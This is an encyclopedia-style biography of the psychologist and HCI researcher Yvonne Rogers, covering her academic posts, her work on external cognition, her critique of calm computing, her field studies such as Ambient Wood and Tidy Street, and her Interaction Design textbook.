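# Yvonne Rogers: career, research and books in human-computer interaction

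## How did Yvonne Rogers go from psychology to directing the UCL Interaction Centre?

Yvonne Rogers is a British psychologist and computer scientist who studies how people use technology and how to design it for them. She is professor of interaction design at University College London (UCL), where she became director of the UCL Interaction Centre, or UCLIC. Before that she held chairs at the University of Sussex, Indiana University and the Open University.

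Rogers works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers and other digital technology. Her present chair is in interaction design, the design of digital products, such as ticket machines and museum guides on phones, around what people do with them, including uses away from a desk and screen. The Royal Society, in *Professor Yvonne Rogers FRS*, counts her among the leaders who created ubiquitous computing, which builds computing into everyday objects and places, such as a table whose whole surface responds to touch. She also has an entry in the HCI Pioneers Project of Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The project describes the backgrounds and contributions of people who broke new ground in HCI, as Mynatt (2016) explains in *Encounters with HCI pioneers*.

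### From psychology to icons

Rogers took a bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of Wales in 1982 and a master's in ergonomics at UCL in 1983. Ergonomics, also called human factors, is the study of how to fit tools, machines and workplaces to the people who use them. It was a natural way into computing for a psychologist in the early 1980s, because computers were fast becoming the tools that most needed to be fitted to their users. Rogers told the careers website EngineerGirl in *Yvonne Rogers* that she chose psychology and then got into human factors and human-computer interaction.

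She went back to Wales for a doctorate in HCI, with a thesis called *Icon Design for the User Interface*. Computers were then moving from typed commands to graphical interfaces, where the user points at small pictures. A printer is easy to draw, but "undo" is an action with no obvious picture, so the designer needs some idea of how people get from a picture to a meaning. That question is as much about perception and memory as about software, and it suited someone with her two earlier degrees.

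Biographical records date Rogers's doctorate to 1988 and her thesis to 1989. A thesis normally comes before the degree, so one of the years may be wrong, or 1989 may be when a library catalogued the thesis. It is sensible to give 1988 for the degree and 1989 when citing the thesis.

### Sussex, 1992 to 2003

In 1992 Rogers joined the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences at Sussex, which covered the study of both minds and computers. There she co-founded the Interact Lab. The Indiana University Alumni Association, in its magazine issue *‘Tyger! Tyger! Burning Bright’* (2003), described the lab as an interdisciplinary centre for research on how people, technologies and representations interact.

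The word "representations" shows how far her subject had grown since the thesis. Icons are one kind of representation, and at Sussex she worked on many others, including diagrams, sketches, animations, multimedia and virtual environments. She also moved from asking whether people can recognise a picture to asking what happens in their thinking when they make one, alter it, or use several together to learn or solve a problem. She and her Sussex colleague Mike Scaife developed this work into a theory called external cognition.

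Rogers was a full professor at Sussex by 2003, when she arrived in Indiana still holding a Sussex chair in computer science and artificial intelligence. Some biographies call her a professor at Sussex for the entire period from 1992 to 2003, but they probably mean only that she was on the staff. A full chair in 1992 would have come about four years after her doctorate, which is very quick for a British university.

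Towards the end of her Sussex years she also became one of the principal investigators of Equator, a British research project on how physical and digital experience fit together. Principal investigators are responsible for a grant and direct the work it funds. Equator ran from 2000 to 2007, overlapping with her posts at Sussex, Indiana and the Open University. The biography on her textbook's website, *About The Authors*, credits her with pioneering "ubiquitous learning" there, meaning lessons that use computing spread through a place. In one project, Ambient Wood, children explored a wood with wireless probes, a very different setting from her early research with pictures on a monitor.

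### Indiana, 2003 to 2006

Rogers moved to the United States in 2003 with a joint appointment in two of Indiana University's schools, Informatics and Library and Information Science. *SLIS welcomes newest faculty member Dr. Yvonne Rogers*, an August 2003 interview from the university, lists her as professor of information science, professor of informatics and adjunct professor of cognitive science.

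In keeping with her many titles, Rogers said in the interview that she resisted being "pigeon-holed" as a computer scientist, a psychologist or an HCI expert. Her reason was that many problems in HCI have technical, social, cognitive and design sides, and a researcher who knows the concepts and methods of several fields can both theorise about the larger picture and work out what to build. She added that this also takes teams drawn from several disciplines, since it is a lot to ask of one person.

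Her research plans centred on shared interactive tabletops and wall boards. An ordinary personal computer has one keyboard and one mouse, and whoever holds them controls it. Several people can work together at a tabletop display, which raises questions that a study of single users cannot answer, such as how a group divides up a task. Rogers was setting up a series of user studies with Mitsubishi Electric Research Labs in Boston, which had built some of the most advanced tabletops of the day. The studies would examine how people collaborate and learn together around the tabletops.

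Her second aim was to develop frameworks for technology "beyond the desktop" that would cover its physical and social aspects as well as the cognitive ones. According to the Alumni Association's profile, her work had taken the same turn, and her recent interest was in physicality, embodiment and tangibility, or what changes when a representation is an object that a person can pick up and move, or a place to walk through, instead of an image on a screen. Representations were still her theme, and the profile says she cared less about the devices themselves than about the digital representations they carry and how these could extend what people can do.

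Her teaching changed in the same direction. She inherited a course called "Information Usage and the Cognitive Artifact", a title she described as a legacy from the past, and renamed it "Concepts and Contemporary Issues in HCI". In the first part, students learned theories developed for HCI, then applied them to particular technologies to find out for themselves which theories helped designers. In the second part, they studied topics the field had only recently taken up, including emotion, embodiment and the social side of interaction, and considered whether the newer theories were also useful for designing systems.

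### The Open University, 2006 to 2011

Rogers returned to Britain in 2006 as professor of human-computer interaction in the Computing Department of the Open University, which teaches mainly at a distance. Malone, in *Authors of One of the Most Popular Texts on Interaction Design*, traces her partnership with Jenny Preece and Helen Sharp to an earlier course they created for the university, the first distance course in HCI. The course was the basis for the textbook they later wrote.

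At the Open University she directed the Pervasive Interaction Lab ("pervasive computing" is another name for ubiquitous computing). According to a 2008 biographical note in *Interfaces*, the British HCI Group's magazine, her research focused on augmenting everyday, learning and work activities with novel interactive technologies, and she was still a visiting professor at Indiana.

Interest in tabletops continued in her wider circle. ChatLab, a research group at Sussex, lists as associates both Rogers and Rowanne Fleck, who worked on a project called ShareIT. Fleck explored how technology, including a new tabletop computer, might support children working together in the same place.

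In these years Rogers also began to write about the state of HCI as a whole. She wrote "Challenging HCI practice", in the same issue of *Interfaces*, with Abigail Sellen, Tom Rodden and Richard Harper. They described a field in the middle of a renaissance, with interests that now included emotion, ecology and culture. They wrote that people were depending on technology more than ever and keeping a growing digital record of their lives, and that computers would soon reach a farmer in Peru as readily as a schoolchild in India. They also wrote that learning was changing, now that someone could listen to a podcast about pollution while cycling home.

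They then asked practitioners whether the profession could go on refining its trusted methods or needed to change direction. Those methods included contextual design (studying people in their own surroundings before designing for them), user testing and the analysis of usage data. A year later Rogers (2009) took up the theme alone in *The Changing Face of Human-Computer Interaction in the Age of Ubiquitous Computing*, which begins, "HCI is reinventing itself."

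That description also fits her own path fairly well. A laboratory user test works well for an icon, which will look much the same on the user's desk, but less well for a device meant for a wood or a kitchen, where the surroundings are much of what the researcher needs to study.

### University College London, from 2011

Rogers came to UCL as professor of interaction design in September 2011, twenty-eight years after taking her master's degree there. That date comes from the Collège de France page *Yvonne Rogers*. The University of Bremen page *Prof. Yvonne Rogers* dates the chair to 2012, but the earlier date is better because it is more exact and her Open University post ended that year.

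UCLIC is an interdisciplinary research centre in UCL's Department of Computer Science. UCL's job advertisement *Lecturer in Human-Centered AI* (2026) lists its subjects as human-computer interaction, digital technologies and user-centred research, teaching and innovation. Rogers seems to have become its director on arrival or soon after, because the biography on the textbook's website already calls her director and mentions a research fellowship she had yet to begin. She also served as a deputy head of the department. In the EngineerGirl profile, she says her working day includes teaching, managing, meetings, mentoring students, writing papers and running studies, which suggests that she runs a group and still does research.

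Her work then turned to cities, and she was a principal investigator at an institute for sustainable and connected cities that UCL ran with the chip maker Intel. Such research depends on the Internet of Things, everyday objects that collect data through sensors and send it over a network, such as a meter that reports a household's electricity use. Rogers was interested in the residents, and MPavilion's *Yvonne Rogers*, a speaker's biography from 2017, describes her focus at the time as human-centred data and people in the Internet of Things in urban settings. Much of this work consisted of studies "in the wild", carried out where people live instead of in a laboratory.

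It is unclear whether Rogers still directs UCLIC. In 2026, the University of Vaasa in Finland introduced her in *Keynote Speakers* as the centre's director, but other biographies from that year mention only her professorship. AcademicJobs, a recruitment website, reports that Nadia Berthouze became director in 2025. Berthouze, a UCLIC professor who works on computers that recognise emotion and pain from the way people move, was previously the centre's deputy director and acting director.

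Neither kind of evidence is strong, because speakers' biographies often list posts they have left, and a recruitment website is not a UCL source. Still, the claim about 2025 is specific and the successor is plausible, and a handover would explain why some of the newer biographies leave out the title. It is safe to say that Rogers directed the centre from about 2011 until at least the start of 2025. Whether she continued after that is unclear, though her professorship is not in doubt.

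### Posts held alongside UCL

Rogers has kept ties with her former employers. *About The Authors* lists visiting professorships at Sussex, Indiana and the Open University, and sabbaticals at Stanford, the University of California, San Diego, Queensland University and Apple. She is also an international partner investigator for the Australian research centre Digital Child. According to Digital Child's *Professor Yvonne Rogers*, she contributes expertise in designing and evaluating technology for children.

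From 2019 to 2025 she held an Excellence Chair in the "Minds, Media, Machines" research area at the University of Bremen, where the computer scientist Rainer Malaka was her host. She and her Bremen colleagues studied how people's personal health data, combined with AI methods, could improve their own health and well-being. Bremen describes the approach as human-centred, which distinguishes it from health research that treats patients mainly as a source of data.

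In November 2022, Digital Catapult, a British organisation that helps companies adopt advanced digital technology, announced Rogers as one of three new non-executive directors (Digital Catapult, 2022). Non-executive directors sit on the board and oversee an organisation without running it. By its own count, Digital Catapult had worked with more than 2,450 small businesses in the five years to 2022. The other two new directors were Jessica Cecil, a former BBC chief of staff, and Belinda Howell, who runs a sustainability consultancy, and the three appointments gave the board a majority of women. Rogers's entry in the official Companies House register, *Yvonne Ruth ROGERS*, dates her appointment to 2 November 2022. It also lists her as a director of Lets Think Limited from March 2022, with her occupation given as chief technology officer.

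A year into the role, she gave Digital Catapult an interview, *UCL’s leading interaction design expert shares her thoughts* (2023). The programme that had impressed her most was SONIC Labs, a testbed where equipment makers try out their products as part of Britain's effort to widen its choice of 5G suppliers. She thought the organisation's main task was to work with the big technology companies so that small firms could use tools such as generative AI, which need enormous computing power. She also remembered the view over the London skyline at her first board meeting and the orderly discussion, which she contrasted with the "a bit more chaotic" meetings she attended in universities.

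## What ideas and studies is she known for?

Rogers is known for a theory of how diagrams help people think, an argument about what ubiquitous computing should be for, and studies of new technology in places such as a wood, an office building and a street. Throughout this work, she wants technology to give people something to think or act with, and she is wary of claims that it helps if nobody can explain how it does.

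### External cognition

By the mid-1990s designers could offer learners animations and virtual reality, and many assumed that these would work better than printed diagrams. In *External cognition*, Scaife and Rogers (1996) listed the common beliefs: pictures are better than sentences, three dimensions better than two, moving diagrams better than still ones, and virtual reality better than animation. Many experiments had found that pictures helped people, but researchers had no detailed theory of why, so designers could not tell whether an expensive animation would help a learner more than a sketch.

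Scaife and Rogers blamed part of the trouble on what they called the "resemblance fallacy". Researchers tended to assume that a picture produces a similar picture in the mind, or an animation a similar moving model, and that this makes thinking easier. Scaife and Rogers objected that the resemblance explains nothing, because people still have to learn to read a picture and connect it with what they know. A circuit diagram, for example, is meaningless to anyone who has not learned the symbols.

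One experiment they reviewed, by Kaiser and colleagues in 1992, shows why this matters. People had to predict the path of a ball as it left a C-shaped tube. Given a still drawing, they often wrongly said the ball would keep curving. When they chose between animations, they almost always picked the correct one, in which the ball goes straight. But people who saw the animation first did no better on the drawing afterwards than people who saw only the drawing. The animation helped them recognise the right answer, but they apparently hadn't learned a principle they could reuse.

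Scaife and Rogers proposed studying how representations on the page and in the head work together, and coined the term external cognition for this approach. They described it with three concepts:

- **Computational offloading** is the saving in mental effort when a representation does some of the work. In a geometry problem, people can see in a diagram how the lines relate, but have to work it out from a written description.
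- **Re-representation** concerns how different forms of the same problem make it easier or harder. Multiplying 68 by 10 takes a moment, while LXVIII times X is hard for anyone used to decimal numbers.
- **Graphical constraining** is the way a picture limits the conclusions a reader can draw. If a circle for dogs sits inside a circle for mammals, and that sits inside a circle for animals, the dogs cannot be outside the animals.

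A logic puzzle shows how these work together. Suppose that Ann is in Leeds or Bob is in York, or both. Suppose also that Bob is in York or Cath is in Hull, or both. If Bob is not in York, Ann must be in Leeds and Cath in Hull. The puzzle is harder than it looks because the two statements allow five combinations, and someone working from the sentences has to keep track of them.

In 1993 the psychologists Bauer and Johnson-Laird tested people on problems of this type, in words and as diagrams. One diagram was a jigsaw in which the solver had to complete a path by putting shapes that stood for people into slots that stood for places. In a jigsaw for the puzzle above, either Ann's or Bob's piece would complete the first stretch of the path, and either Bob's or Cath's would complete the second. Without Bob's piece, the solver can see that Ann's has to fill the first gap and Cath's the second.

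People solved the jigsaw problems faster and more accurately than the verbal ones, and a diagram of an electrical circuit helped in the same way. However, an earlier diagram with arbitrary, abstract symbols had not helped, so putting the problem in pictures was not enough. Bauer and Johnson-Laird thought diagrams helped people keep track of the alternative possibilities. Scaife and Rogers thought it more likely that the jigsaw and its instructions had turned the puzzle into a different, simpler task. Their explanation fits the failure of the abstract diagram, which also set out the alternatives. But the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the instructions changed along with the picture.

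Scaife and Rogers also stressed the role of practice. Physics experts draw conclusions that novices miss when looking at the same diagram, and reading a diagram may seem effortless only because people have done it so often. Scaife and Rogers were just as cautious about virtual reality, citing a study in which people trained in a virtual environment learned skills that didn't help them do the same task in the real world.

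Rogers and her co-author advised designers to consider what people can do with a representation as well as what they see in it. Students often write on a diagram as they work, which keeps a record of their reasoning, but a printed diagram gives no feedback. An interactive simulation can show what happens when the user changes something, though it is usually harder to annotate. The paper on external cognition reviews other people's experiments and reports no new ones, so external cognition is better seen as a framework than as a tested theory. It helps designers ask good questions, but they cannot use it to calculate how much effort a particular diagram will save.

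Scaife was the paper's first author, and the theory is as much his as hers. He used the same three concepts again when he reviewed research on diagrams with Cheng and Lowe.

### The argument against calm computing

Ubiquitous computing raised a similar question about how much a room or a house should do for the people in it. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC in California, gave the most influential answer. He expected computers to be everywhere and thought they should therefore stay out of the way. Information would move to the centre of a person's attention when needed and then back to the edge. Weiser and Brown (1996) called this approach "calm technology" in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*.

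Weiser also had a social reason. According to Takayama (2017), he believed the basic problem with the personal computer was that it took people away from one another and the world around them.

In a 1991 article, Weiser imagined a day in the life of Sal, a single mother and executive. Her alarm clock detects that she is about to wake and asks whether she wants coffee. Her windows show traces of her neighbours' movements that morning, and computers later help her with traffic and parking.

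In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, Rogers (2006) argued that the field needed a new direction. Her technical objection was that a system cannot act on someone's behalf unless it can tell what they want. Sensors can record where people are and what time it is, but studies of daily life had found that people's habits and motives were too varied and subtle to predict from such data. She expected such systems to succeed only in very restricted settings.

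Her example was BlueEyes, an IBM project to build computers that could sense a person's physical and emotional state. Its website listed, as one of its achievements, a television that turned on when someone made eye contact with it. Rogers pointed out that the television might also turn on when someone reading a book briefly stared into space. People misread one another too, but she thought they would be less forgiving of a machine that repeatedly misread them.

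She also doubted that people should want to live like Sal, whom she compared to a Victorian aristocrat surrounded by servants trained to be invisible. People may become worse at remembering, planning and deciding if their surroundings do these things for them. She worried about privacy too. In one residential care home, researchers had put sensors in the beds to track changes in the residents' weight. The sensors could also reveal who was sleeping badly, or that a second person had got into a bed, which residents might not want their families to know.

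The claim about passivity has less evidence behind it than the technical one. Rogers put it mainly as a set of questions and cited no experiment in which people's memory or judgement had declined. But the worry about dependence grows as machines get better at anticipating what people want, even though the same progress weakens the technical objection.

Rogers's praise for diagrams that save mental effort is compatible with her objection to surroundings that save even more, if what matters is who does the reasoning. Someone using a jigsaw diagram still solves the puzzle, but someone whose house is programmed to anticipate their needs no longer decides what they need.

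Rogers's alternative was to move from proactive computing to "proactive people". Designers would build sets of tools for a particular activity and place, which teachers, doctors or scientists could set up and adapt without a large team of computer scientists. She saw promise in using such tools for learning and play, for scientific work, and to help people change their habits. For example, sensor data from a vineyard could help growers decide when to spray or pick the grapes. Another project combined a pedometer with a mobile phone so that groups of teenage girls could compare how much they walked. Rogers distinguished this from the monitoring in the care home, because the girls controlled the data and acted on it themselves.

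In 2009 Rogers connected this programme with Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to use computers to extend the human intellect. She wanted to widen his aim from intellect to behaviour in general.

Matthew Aylett and Aaron Quigley replied to Rogers in *The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing* (2015), a sarcastic survey of the whole field. They credited her with challenging ideas that few had effectively challenged before, but thought she was "mistaken" to use calm computing as the name for systems that predict what people want and act on it. Their counterexample was Sal, who can accept or refuse the coffee she is offered. They also quoted Weiser's wish for people to remain "serene and in control". They thought he did not object to engaging technology and was only pointing out that nobody can engage with twenty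 devices at once.

They are right about Weiser's stated aim, and Rogers's criticism applies best to systems that act without asking. But Sal's clock has already used her movements to guess that she is waking, and her windows show the neighbours' movements without her asking. So Weiser's vision also includes anticipation, even if he wanted people to make the final decision.

### Research in the wild

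Setting matters a great deal to this kind of technology, so in her 2006 paper Rogers called for more studies of it "in situ or the wild", to see how people adapt it and make it their own. The phrase "in the wild" comes from *Cognition in the Wild*, a 1995 book by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. Some HCI researchers in Africa have since questioned the connotations of "wild".

Rogers and Paul Marshall set out the approach in their book *Research in the Wild* (2017). They distinguish it from ethnography, in which researchers usually observe what people already do and then draw lessons for design. Researchers in the wild put something new into a place and study how people respond. The device need not meet a known need or fit existing habits, and researchers may even intend it to disrupt those habits. The book's framework combines technology, design, theory and on-site study.

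Researchers lose experimental control when they work in the wild. In a laboratory, they can assign people at random to two versions of a device and keep everything else the same, so a difference in the results probably comes from the device. On a street, the weather changes, neighbours talk to one another and some people drop out. Adams, FitzGerald and Priestnall (2013), in *Of Catwalk Technologies and Boundary Creatures*, write that researchers in the wild have to balance many conflicting needs, but that working there can also lead to inventions that would never have come about in a controlled setting.

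In 2006 Rogers wrote that research on changing habits needed long-term studies to show convincingly that the timely data and the type of feedback caused the change. Her own best-known field studies only partly meet this demanding standard.

### Ambient Wood

Ambient Wood, the Equator project for children, applied external cognition outdoors. The children used wireless probes to measure things such as how light or damp a spot was, and handmade devices for listening, recording and viewing. The devices presented things that the children could not normally see or hear, including the sounds of biological processes and video clips of life cycles. Some of this material appeared when a child walked into a particular area, and the children collected the rest themselves. The researchers also combined data from the visit into pictures of how the children had explored. They wanted the children to start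 their own inquiries and then reflect on what they found.

In a related project, the Hunting of the Snark, pairs of children aged six to eight had to find out about an imaginary creature by feeding it, walking with it and flying with it. The creature responded with sounds, images and animations but never appeared whole. Afterwards the children often described its personality at length, based only on these glimpses.

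Rogers reported that evaluations of such projects were positive and that participants gained a better understanding, were very engaged, and could step back and think about their choices. But she was describing a whole group of projects and gave no participant numbers or test scores for Ambient Wood, so her summary does not show how much more the children learned than they would have on an ordinary field trip. She herself asked why anyone should go to such lengths when children can be highly creative with a cardboard box, and answered that the two offer different experiences and neither is necessarily better. She also admitted that many of the pioneering projects needed a lot of equipment, money and researchers' time, which makes them hard for a school to copy.

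### The lights and the stairs

The stairs study took place in an Open University building where people could choose between the stairs and the lift. Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010), in *Ambient influence*, wanted to encourage people to take the stairs as they chose, and to make them think about what everyone in the building was doing. They put twinkling lights in the carpet to lure people to the stairs. They also hung up Clouds, an installation described in an Open University video about the project, in which grey balloons represented the stairs and orange ones the lift. Pressure pads around the building recorded how many people used each, and a screen at the entrance displayed the figures.

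People said they were not aware of changing their behaviour, but the logged data showed a significant change. The researchers needed both interviews and logs to find this, because they might have concluded from the interviews alone that the displays did nothing, and the logs did not record whether people were aware of any effect.

The mismatch may have arisen because the displays influenced people without their noticing, or because people noticed but didn't like to say so. Most of the change may also have come from people the researchers did not question, since a pressure pad records footsteps but not who made them. "Significant" here means that the change is unlikely to be explained by chance, and is not a measure of its size. Some people also found the lights hard to interpret, which makes it less likely that everyone was responding to the intended message.

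The result also fits slightly awkwardly with Rogers's 2006 call for technology that engages people and makes them reflect, because these displays may have worked at the edge of attention, much as Weiser imagined. Rogers and her colleagues discussed whether such displays influence people consciously or unconsciously, and left the question open.

### Tidy Street

Rogers saw nudging as a way to help people do things they already wanted to do. In The Independent's *A gentle nudge in the right direction*, she described it as giving people information that moves their behaviour "towards values they care about". Her example was a supermarket trolley with a sensor and a row of lights on the handle. When a shopper scanned a product, four lights meant it came from the UK, eight from elsewhere in Europe, and sixteen from further away. The display was simple because shoppers make quick decisions and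 ignore most of the information in front of them, as Rogers had noted in 2009.

In 2011 her group tried the idea on a whole street in Brighton. Residents of Tidy Street tracked their electricity use, and a graffiti artist called Snub drew the results on the road. According to *Tidy Street reduces electricity usage with transparency and graffiti*, he added to the drawing each day to compare the street's use with the Brighton average, while each household's figures stayed private.

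Keeping the figures private may have avoided a known problem. In a 2007 experiment, people learned how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut down, but light users tended to use more. Tidy Street residents could see their energy use as a group without learning who was above or below the average.

Early in the project, the street's electricity use had fallen by 15%. That is a large drop, but the project covered only one street of willing participants, and it was spring, when people need less lighting anyway. The researchers could compare the street with the Brighton average, but similar streets randomly assigned to have no drawing would have been a better comparison.

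The effect on most households also seems to have been short-lived. After three weeks the drawing had filled the road, and the researchers asked residents to continue. Grist's *Change hurts* (2011) reports that 80% agreed, but by six weeks only half were taking part. As with the stairs, what people said did not match what they did, though this time they did less than they had said they would. After six months, three households were still checking their meters every day. Two had kept their electricity use down, while the third was still recording its use but had not cut it by much.

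## Which books did she write, with whom, and what honours followed?

Rogers's best-known book is *Interaction Design: Beyond Human-Computer Interaction*, a textbook she writes with Jenny Preece and Helen Sharp, which has had six editions since 2002. She has also written a short book about theory and co-edited a report on what HCI should be like by 2020.

### Preece, Sharp and the 1994 textbook

Preece earned her doctorate at the Open University and moved to the United States in 1996. She studies online communities, and according to Malone she coined the term "empathic communities" for the supportive behaviour she saw among their members. She published a book on designing online communities in 2000, several years before Facebook. She was dean of the University of Maryland's information college from 2005 to 2015, and has since studied how technology can help volunteers collect good data about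 plants and animals.

Sharp studied mathematics at UCL and worked in software development before she began teaching computing at the Open University in 1987. She became interested in HCI after watching frustrated users invent workarounds for faults in their software. She is a professor of software engineering at the Open University, where she studies how professional developers work.

After creating the distance course, the two of them and Rogers wrote their first textbook, *Human-Computer Interaction* (Preece, Rogers and colleagues, 1994), with David Benyon, Simon Holland and Tom Carey. Perlman (1994) assessed it in *Book review* for the bulletin of SIGCHI, the HCI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The publisher described the book as balancing technical and cognitive issues and covering new areas such as multimedia and virtual environments.

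Preece, Rogers and Sharp published the first edition of *Interaction Design* in January 2002. Malone dates it to 1994, but she seems to have confused the two books.

### What *Interaction Design* teaches

*Interaction Design*, which Rogers wrote with Preece and Sharp, is an introduction for students and working designers from many different subjects. It opens with everyday products that people find easy or maddening to use. One example in the fifth edition is about a hotel guest who sees a red light blinking on the bedside phone. The guest guesses that there is a message and follows the printed instructions, but the system asks which room the guest wants to leave a message for. The next instruction leads to the mailbox for the guest's own room, where a recorded voice explains how to leave a message. The guest still doesn't know how to hear any waiting message.

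Each step does what an engineer programmed it to do, but nobody seems to have followed a guest through the whole task. The book teaches a process meant to catch this kind of mistake. Designers first use interviews, questionnaires and observation to find out what people do and need. They turn the results into requirements, which they illustrate with personas (invented but typical users) and scenarios (short stories about someone using the product). Then they build and test a rough prototype, which can be as simple as a set of paper screens, before building anything expensive. They use what they learn to revise the design or even the requirements, so evaluation continues throughout the project.

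Several chapters cover ways to evaluate a design. In a usability test, researchers watch people attempt set tasks. In heuristic evaluation, experts check the product against a list of principles. In A/B testing, a company shows two versions to different groups of users and compares what they do. The book also covers studies outside the laboratory and explains why people's accounts of their behaviour can differ from what they do, a problem Rogers met in both the stairs study and Tidy Street.

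Students get activities and "Dilemmas", in which they weigh both sides of a controversial question. Rogers and her co-authors write that design rarely has a right or wrong answer, although some designs are much better than others. They also quote the designer Alan Cooper's complaint that many new apps ignore principles that designers established in the 1990s, such as offering an "undo" option.

### Six editions

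The authors take turns at coming first, and each has now done so twice:

| Edition | Year | Order of authors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2002 | Preece, Rogers, Sharp |
| Second | 2007 | Sharp, Rogers, Preece |
| Third | 2011 | Rogers, Sharp, Preece |
| Fourth | 2015 | Preece, Sharp, Rogers |
| Fifth | 2019 | Sharp, Preece, Rogers |
| Sixth | 2023 | Rogers, Sharp, Preece |

The rotation suggests they consider their contributions equal. It also means library catalogues and reading lists put the same book under three different authors' names.

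Much of the revision has been to keep up with technology. Rogers, Sharp and Preece (2011) added social networking to *INTERACTION DESIGN*. The largest addition in the fifth edition was a chapter, "Data at Scale", on collecting data about large numbers of people, making sense of it and using it ethically. Rogers and colleagues also rewrote much of the material on social and emotional interaction to cover privacy and addiction, and removed methods that designers no longer used.

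For the sixth edition of *Interaction Design*, a standard textbook, Rogers, Sharp and Preece (2023) updated every chapter and added an epilogue on the field's current challenges and its future. They also renamed the section called "Field Studies" in 2019 to "In-the-Wild Studies", Rogers's term for a method from her own research.

In the preface, Rogers and colleagues write that they tried to keep the new edition the same length. Published listings give 656 pages for the fifth edition and 720 for the sixth, so the attempt may not have fully succeeded, though a layout change could explain some of the difference.

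There seems to be no seventh edition yet. In late 2026, RWTH Aachen's *Jan's Top Ten List of Books on Human-Computer Interaction* still included the sixth. The list is an HCI professor's personal selection and also includes a textbook from 2025. He ranks *Interaction Design* fourth, calling it excellent on the process of designing interfaces but less technical than some rivals.

The University of Bremen reports sales of more than 200,000 copies and six translations. Malone counts seven languages, which may include English. A figure of more than 300,000 copies also circulates and could be newer, but "more than 200,000" is the safer claim.

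Zhengjie Liu of Dalian Maritime University writes in an endorsement for the sixth edition of Preece, Sharp and Rogers's *Interaction Design* that Chinese universities use the book to teach computer science, design, communication and industrial engineering. Heike Winschiers-Theophilus, in another endorsement, calls it the main reference for HCI students in Namibia. Publishers don't print unfavourable endorsements, so these comments are better evidence of the book's reach than of its quality.

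### What reviewers thought

Sri Kurniawan (2003) reviewed the first edition more critically in *Book Review*. She praised the book's structure, exercises and extensive coverage of evaluation. She thought that introducing evaluation early would let students try it on real interfaces sooner, and that some would learn more this way than from theory alone. She also found some repetition, which more advanced readers would not need.

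Kurniawan objected mainly to the title. The ACM already defined HCI broadly, as a discipline concerned with designing, evaluating and building interactive systems for people, and with studying what happens around them. She could not see how the book went "beyond" that, and thought the authors had left readers to work it out.

Kurniawan also complained that the book never clearly defined interaction design. In the preface, the authors called it "designing interactive products to support people in their everyday and working lives". Elsewhere they quoted a definition about designing spaces for human communication, and an expert they interviewed called it a design discipline. She recommended the book for HCI courses but thought it "perhaps premature to call it an interaction design book".

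A year later, Kurniawan (2004) reviewed the same edition more favourably in *Interaction design*. She wrote that the book largely supported its claim to cover more than traditional HCI, citing its treatment of social and psychological questions and of ubiquitous and wearable computing. She also repeated the preface's definition without criticising it, and did not explain why her view had changed. Usowicz (2004), a programmer, gave the book five stars in *Interaction design* and shelved it with the books he expected to reread.

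The 2003 criticism is the more convincing of Kurniawan's two views, because she argues it in detail and the authors have since conceded part of it. By 2019 they were saying that interaction design had traditionally been broader than HCI, "although nowadays, the two increasingly overlap", and had extended their definition to cover the way people communicate and interact. The extended definition makes the purpose clearer but still doesn't separate the two fields, and the word "beyond" in the title now mostly describes what HCI was like when they chose it.

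### *Being Human* (2008)

In March 2007 Microsoft Research held a two-day forum near Seville on what HCI should be like in 2020. Rogers convened it with Tom Rodden of Nottingham University and Richard Harper and Abigail Sellen of Microsoft Research in Cambridge. The four edited the resulting report, *Being Human* (Harper, Rodden and colleagues, 2008), which they meant for general readers as well as specialists.

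The editors thought that HCI had largely succeeded in making computers easier to use, and that it now had to ask what people should use them for. HCI projects usually had four stages: researchers studied users, designed something, built it and evaluated it. The report added a first stage, "understand", in which the team works out which human values the technology should serve.

One of the report's case studies, on tracking and surveillance in families, shows why the order matters. A team that starts by studying users might ask parents how often they want to know where their child is, and then design a clear map. If the team starts with values, it has to consider whether the device is for reassurance or control, and what the child would think of it. It might then design a much vaguer display, or decide not to make a device at all. Rogers had raised a similar worry in 2006 about the sensors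 in the care-home beds.

The report also made forecasts, with mixed results. One diagram showed many people sharing a computer in the 1960s, one computer per user in the 1980s, several in the 2000s, and "thousands of computers per user" from 2020. The 2020 figure was much too high. A well-equipped home by then might have contained dozens of digital devices, and more chips in its car and appliances, but not thousands per person. Online services do run on enormous numbers of computers, but millions of people share them, which is closer to the report's picture of the 1960s.

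Harper and colleagues did better with their prediction that embedded computing would commonly respond to where people are, how they move and what they are doing. By 2020 phones routinely used their owners' location to give directions or call a taxi, and during the pandemic some also warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. They also expected reading to change considerably once screens could fold, roll up or stretch. Folding phones were on sale by 2019, but they were expensive, and most people still read from rigid screens and paper.

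### *HCI Theory* (2012) and later books

In *HCI Theory: Classical, Modern, and Contemporary*, Rogers examined how HCI had used theories borrowed from other fields. Early researchers borrowed mostly from cognitive psychology, using its theories to explain or predict how well people would perform at an interface. One well-known model estimates how long a task will take by adding up the time a skilled user needs for each keystroke, mouse movement and pause for thought. It works for routine tasks done without mistakes, but it is little help in understanding how a family decides whether to put a camera in the living room.

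Rogers calls these early theories "classical". Her "modern" group includes external cognition and social science approaches to how people work together and use the things around them. The "contemporary" group reflects newer interests in design, culture, the body and research in the wild.

She argues that the purpose of theory changed along with the field. Researchers began by testing hypotheses, as in a laboratory science, but later also used theory to describe situations, criticise technologies and come up with new designs. Borrowed theories also have to be translated for designers. A psychologist's account of memory, for example, was not written as a guide to screen design, so someone has to turn it into advice that a designer can use, and much can be lost in the process.

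The book therefore compares what the supporters of each theory promised with what people did with it. Rogers had asked her students at Indiana to do much the same. Usefulness is a sensible test for a field meant to improve design, but a vague or mistaken theory can still give a designer a good idea, so evidence that people use a theory doesn't show that it is true.

Besides *Research in the Wild*, Rogers's later books include *The Secrets of Creative People* (2014).

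### Honours

Her first major award was probably a "dream fellowship" from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It dates from about 2011, when the biography on her textbook's website announced it. According to *About The Authors*, its purpose was to "rethink the relationship between ageing, computing and creativity". Her 2014 book on creative people covered part of the same subject.

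In 2012 SIGCHI elected her to its CHI Academy, which honours leading researchers in HCI. Preece had joined it a year earlier. In 2015 Rogers became an Osher Fellow at the Exploratorium, a hands-on science museum in San Francisco, and in 2017 the ACM made her a fellow. She is also a fellow of the British Computer Society.

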